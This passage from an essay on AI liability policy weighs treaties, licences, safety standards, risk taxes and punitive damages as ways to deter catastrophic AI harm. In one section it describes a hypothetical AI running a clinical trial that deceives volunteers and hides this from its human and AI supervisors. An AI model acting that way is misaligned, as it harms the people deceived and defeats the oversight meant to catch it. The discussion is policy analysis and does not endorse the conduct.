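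As with the Soviet reactors, making the state pay might do little for safety, because taxpayers bear the loss. A €10 billion award against a country of 50 million people would cost €200 per person. If the government fined its own laboratory, the money would return to the treasury that funds the laboratory. Penalizing the people in charge seems more promising. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a company's directors personally liable for a catastrophe if they had not hired independent investigators. A government could apply a similar rule to the managers of a public laboratory.

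Governments that found a joint laboratory could settle most of these problems in its treaty. They could waive immunity both from lawsuits and from seizure of the laboratory's property, and name the court that would hear claims. They could also keep a reserve in a bank outside their control, so that victims would not depend on their goodwill after a disaster.

The treaty should also fix each member's share of any loss above the reserve. If five members had equal shares and the reserve held $50 billion, each would owe $90 billion after a $500 billion catastrophe. If one refused to pay, victims would be $90 billion short unless the others had agreed to cover it. The Space Liability Convention similarly lets a victim's government claim from an organisation's member states if the organisation has not paid within six months.

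How the treaty divides losses could affect safety as well as compensation. The precaution described earlier costs $15 million a year and prevents $25 million of expected harm. A member that provides 2% of the budget and bears 2% of losses would pay $300,000 and save $500,000, so it would vote in favor. If half the harm would fall on non-members whose citizens had no right to claim under the treaty, the member would save only $250,000 and vote against. Letting those citizens claim compensation therefore makes members count harm to non-members when they vote.

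States have been reluctant to accept large liabilities to foreigners, and a laboratory working on weapons would be especially hard to bring before a foreign court. States would probably find it easiest to agree to such liabilities before the laboratory had built anything valuable.

### Licences, safety standards and advance charges

A government can refuse to license a dangerous model whether or not its developer could pay for a catastrophe. It can also set safety standards, such as tests a model must pass before release. Neither measure requires anyone to trace the harm or find a living claimant. Their main advantage over liability is that a government can use them before a model hurts anyone.

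Weil objects that regulators know less about the technology than developers do. Standards are good at spreading existing precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to look for new precautions. He also argues that courts judge a system after it has failed, when they have more evidence about its dangers than a regulator had beforehand.

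That evidence would come too late in the extinction case, so an official would have to estimate the risk beforehand. Weil thinks this makes a tax on AI risk harder to design than a carbon tax, because scientists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide much more easily than the danger from one training run. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that if the charge is too low, the developer doesn't pay for part of the harm. A developer creating $50 million of expected harm a year might face a charge of only $5 million. The $15 million precaution would then save it only $2.5 million in charges, so it would refuse. The paper notes that even a tax that isn't set to match the harm could fund better regulators, who could order the precaution.

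A licence with a simple pass mark does not reward a developer for exceeding it. An accurate charge does, but on its own it might let a rich developer pay to run a risk that no government should allow. Using both would deal with both problems, though either would apply to a state laboratory only if the inspectors were independent of the government that owned the laboratory. Private inspectors might help, and CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI developers, partly to give insurers reliable information about risk.

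Ramakrishnan's strongest argument for regulation is that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models. A test that reveals a danger can later help a victim prove that the company knew about it, which could increase the damages. Discouraging these tests is a serious problem when the developers employ most of the people able to find the danger. A regulator can require the tests, and a legislature could increase damages for companies that failed to run them.

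Ramakrishnan's view has changed as AI has developed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) considered how liability could work before and after governments introduced regulation. Later that year, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says these capabilities are appearing and that liability can't be the main way to control them.

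### Whether preventing small disasters prevents large ones

Liability might still reduce the risk of a catastrophe too large to compensate if smaller disasters have the same causes. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives people into taking part and hides this from the humans and the simpler AI system supervising it. The drug then injures 100 people, who each lose $100,000. A similar system with more ambitious goals and better opportunities could do far more damage, so a developer that fixed the deception would reduce both risks.

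Ordinary damages could be enough to make the fix worth buying if such accidents were common. Ten a year would cost the developer $100 million, twice the average yearly cost of a $500 billion catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. With only one every ten years, preventing them would save the developer $1 million a year, and a fix that cost more would not be worth buying for the developer. Weil proposes punitive damages to make up the difference.

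Conversely, developers may learn to prevent small disasters without addressing the causes of large ones. Weil accepts that they might only "eliminate warning shots", leaving the catastrophic risk almost unchanged. For instance, they could train a model not to deceive people in clinical trials while it still deceived them elsewhere. He would therefore award punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk, a condition that courts would find hard to judge.

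Current lawsuits give little reason for optimism. Many of the best-known cases concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, and several developers now look for signs of distress in users' conversations. These safeguards may save lives, but they would do little to stop someone from using a model to make a biological weapon. Reactor owners similarly overlook filters that protect only the neighbours.

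Liability therefore seems more useful against AI systems that misbehave by themselves than against deliberate mass murder. A model that deceives its supervisors will probably do it many times in small ways, and some of the people it harms will sue. Terrorists trying to make a virus might fail repeatedly without injuring anyone, so the first lawsuit could come only after a catastrophe.
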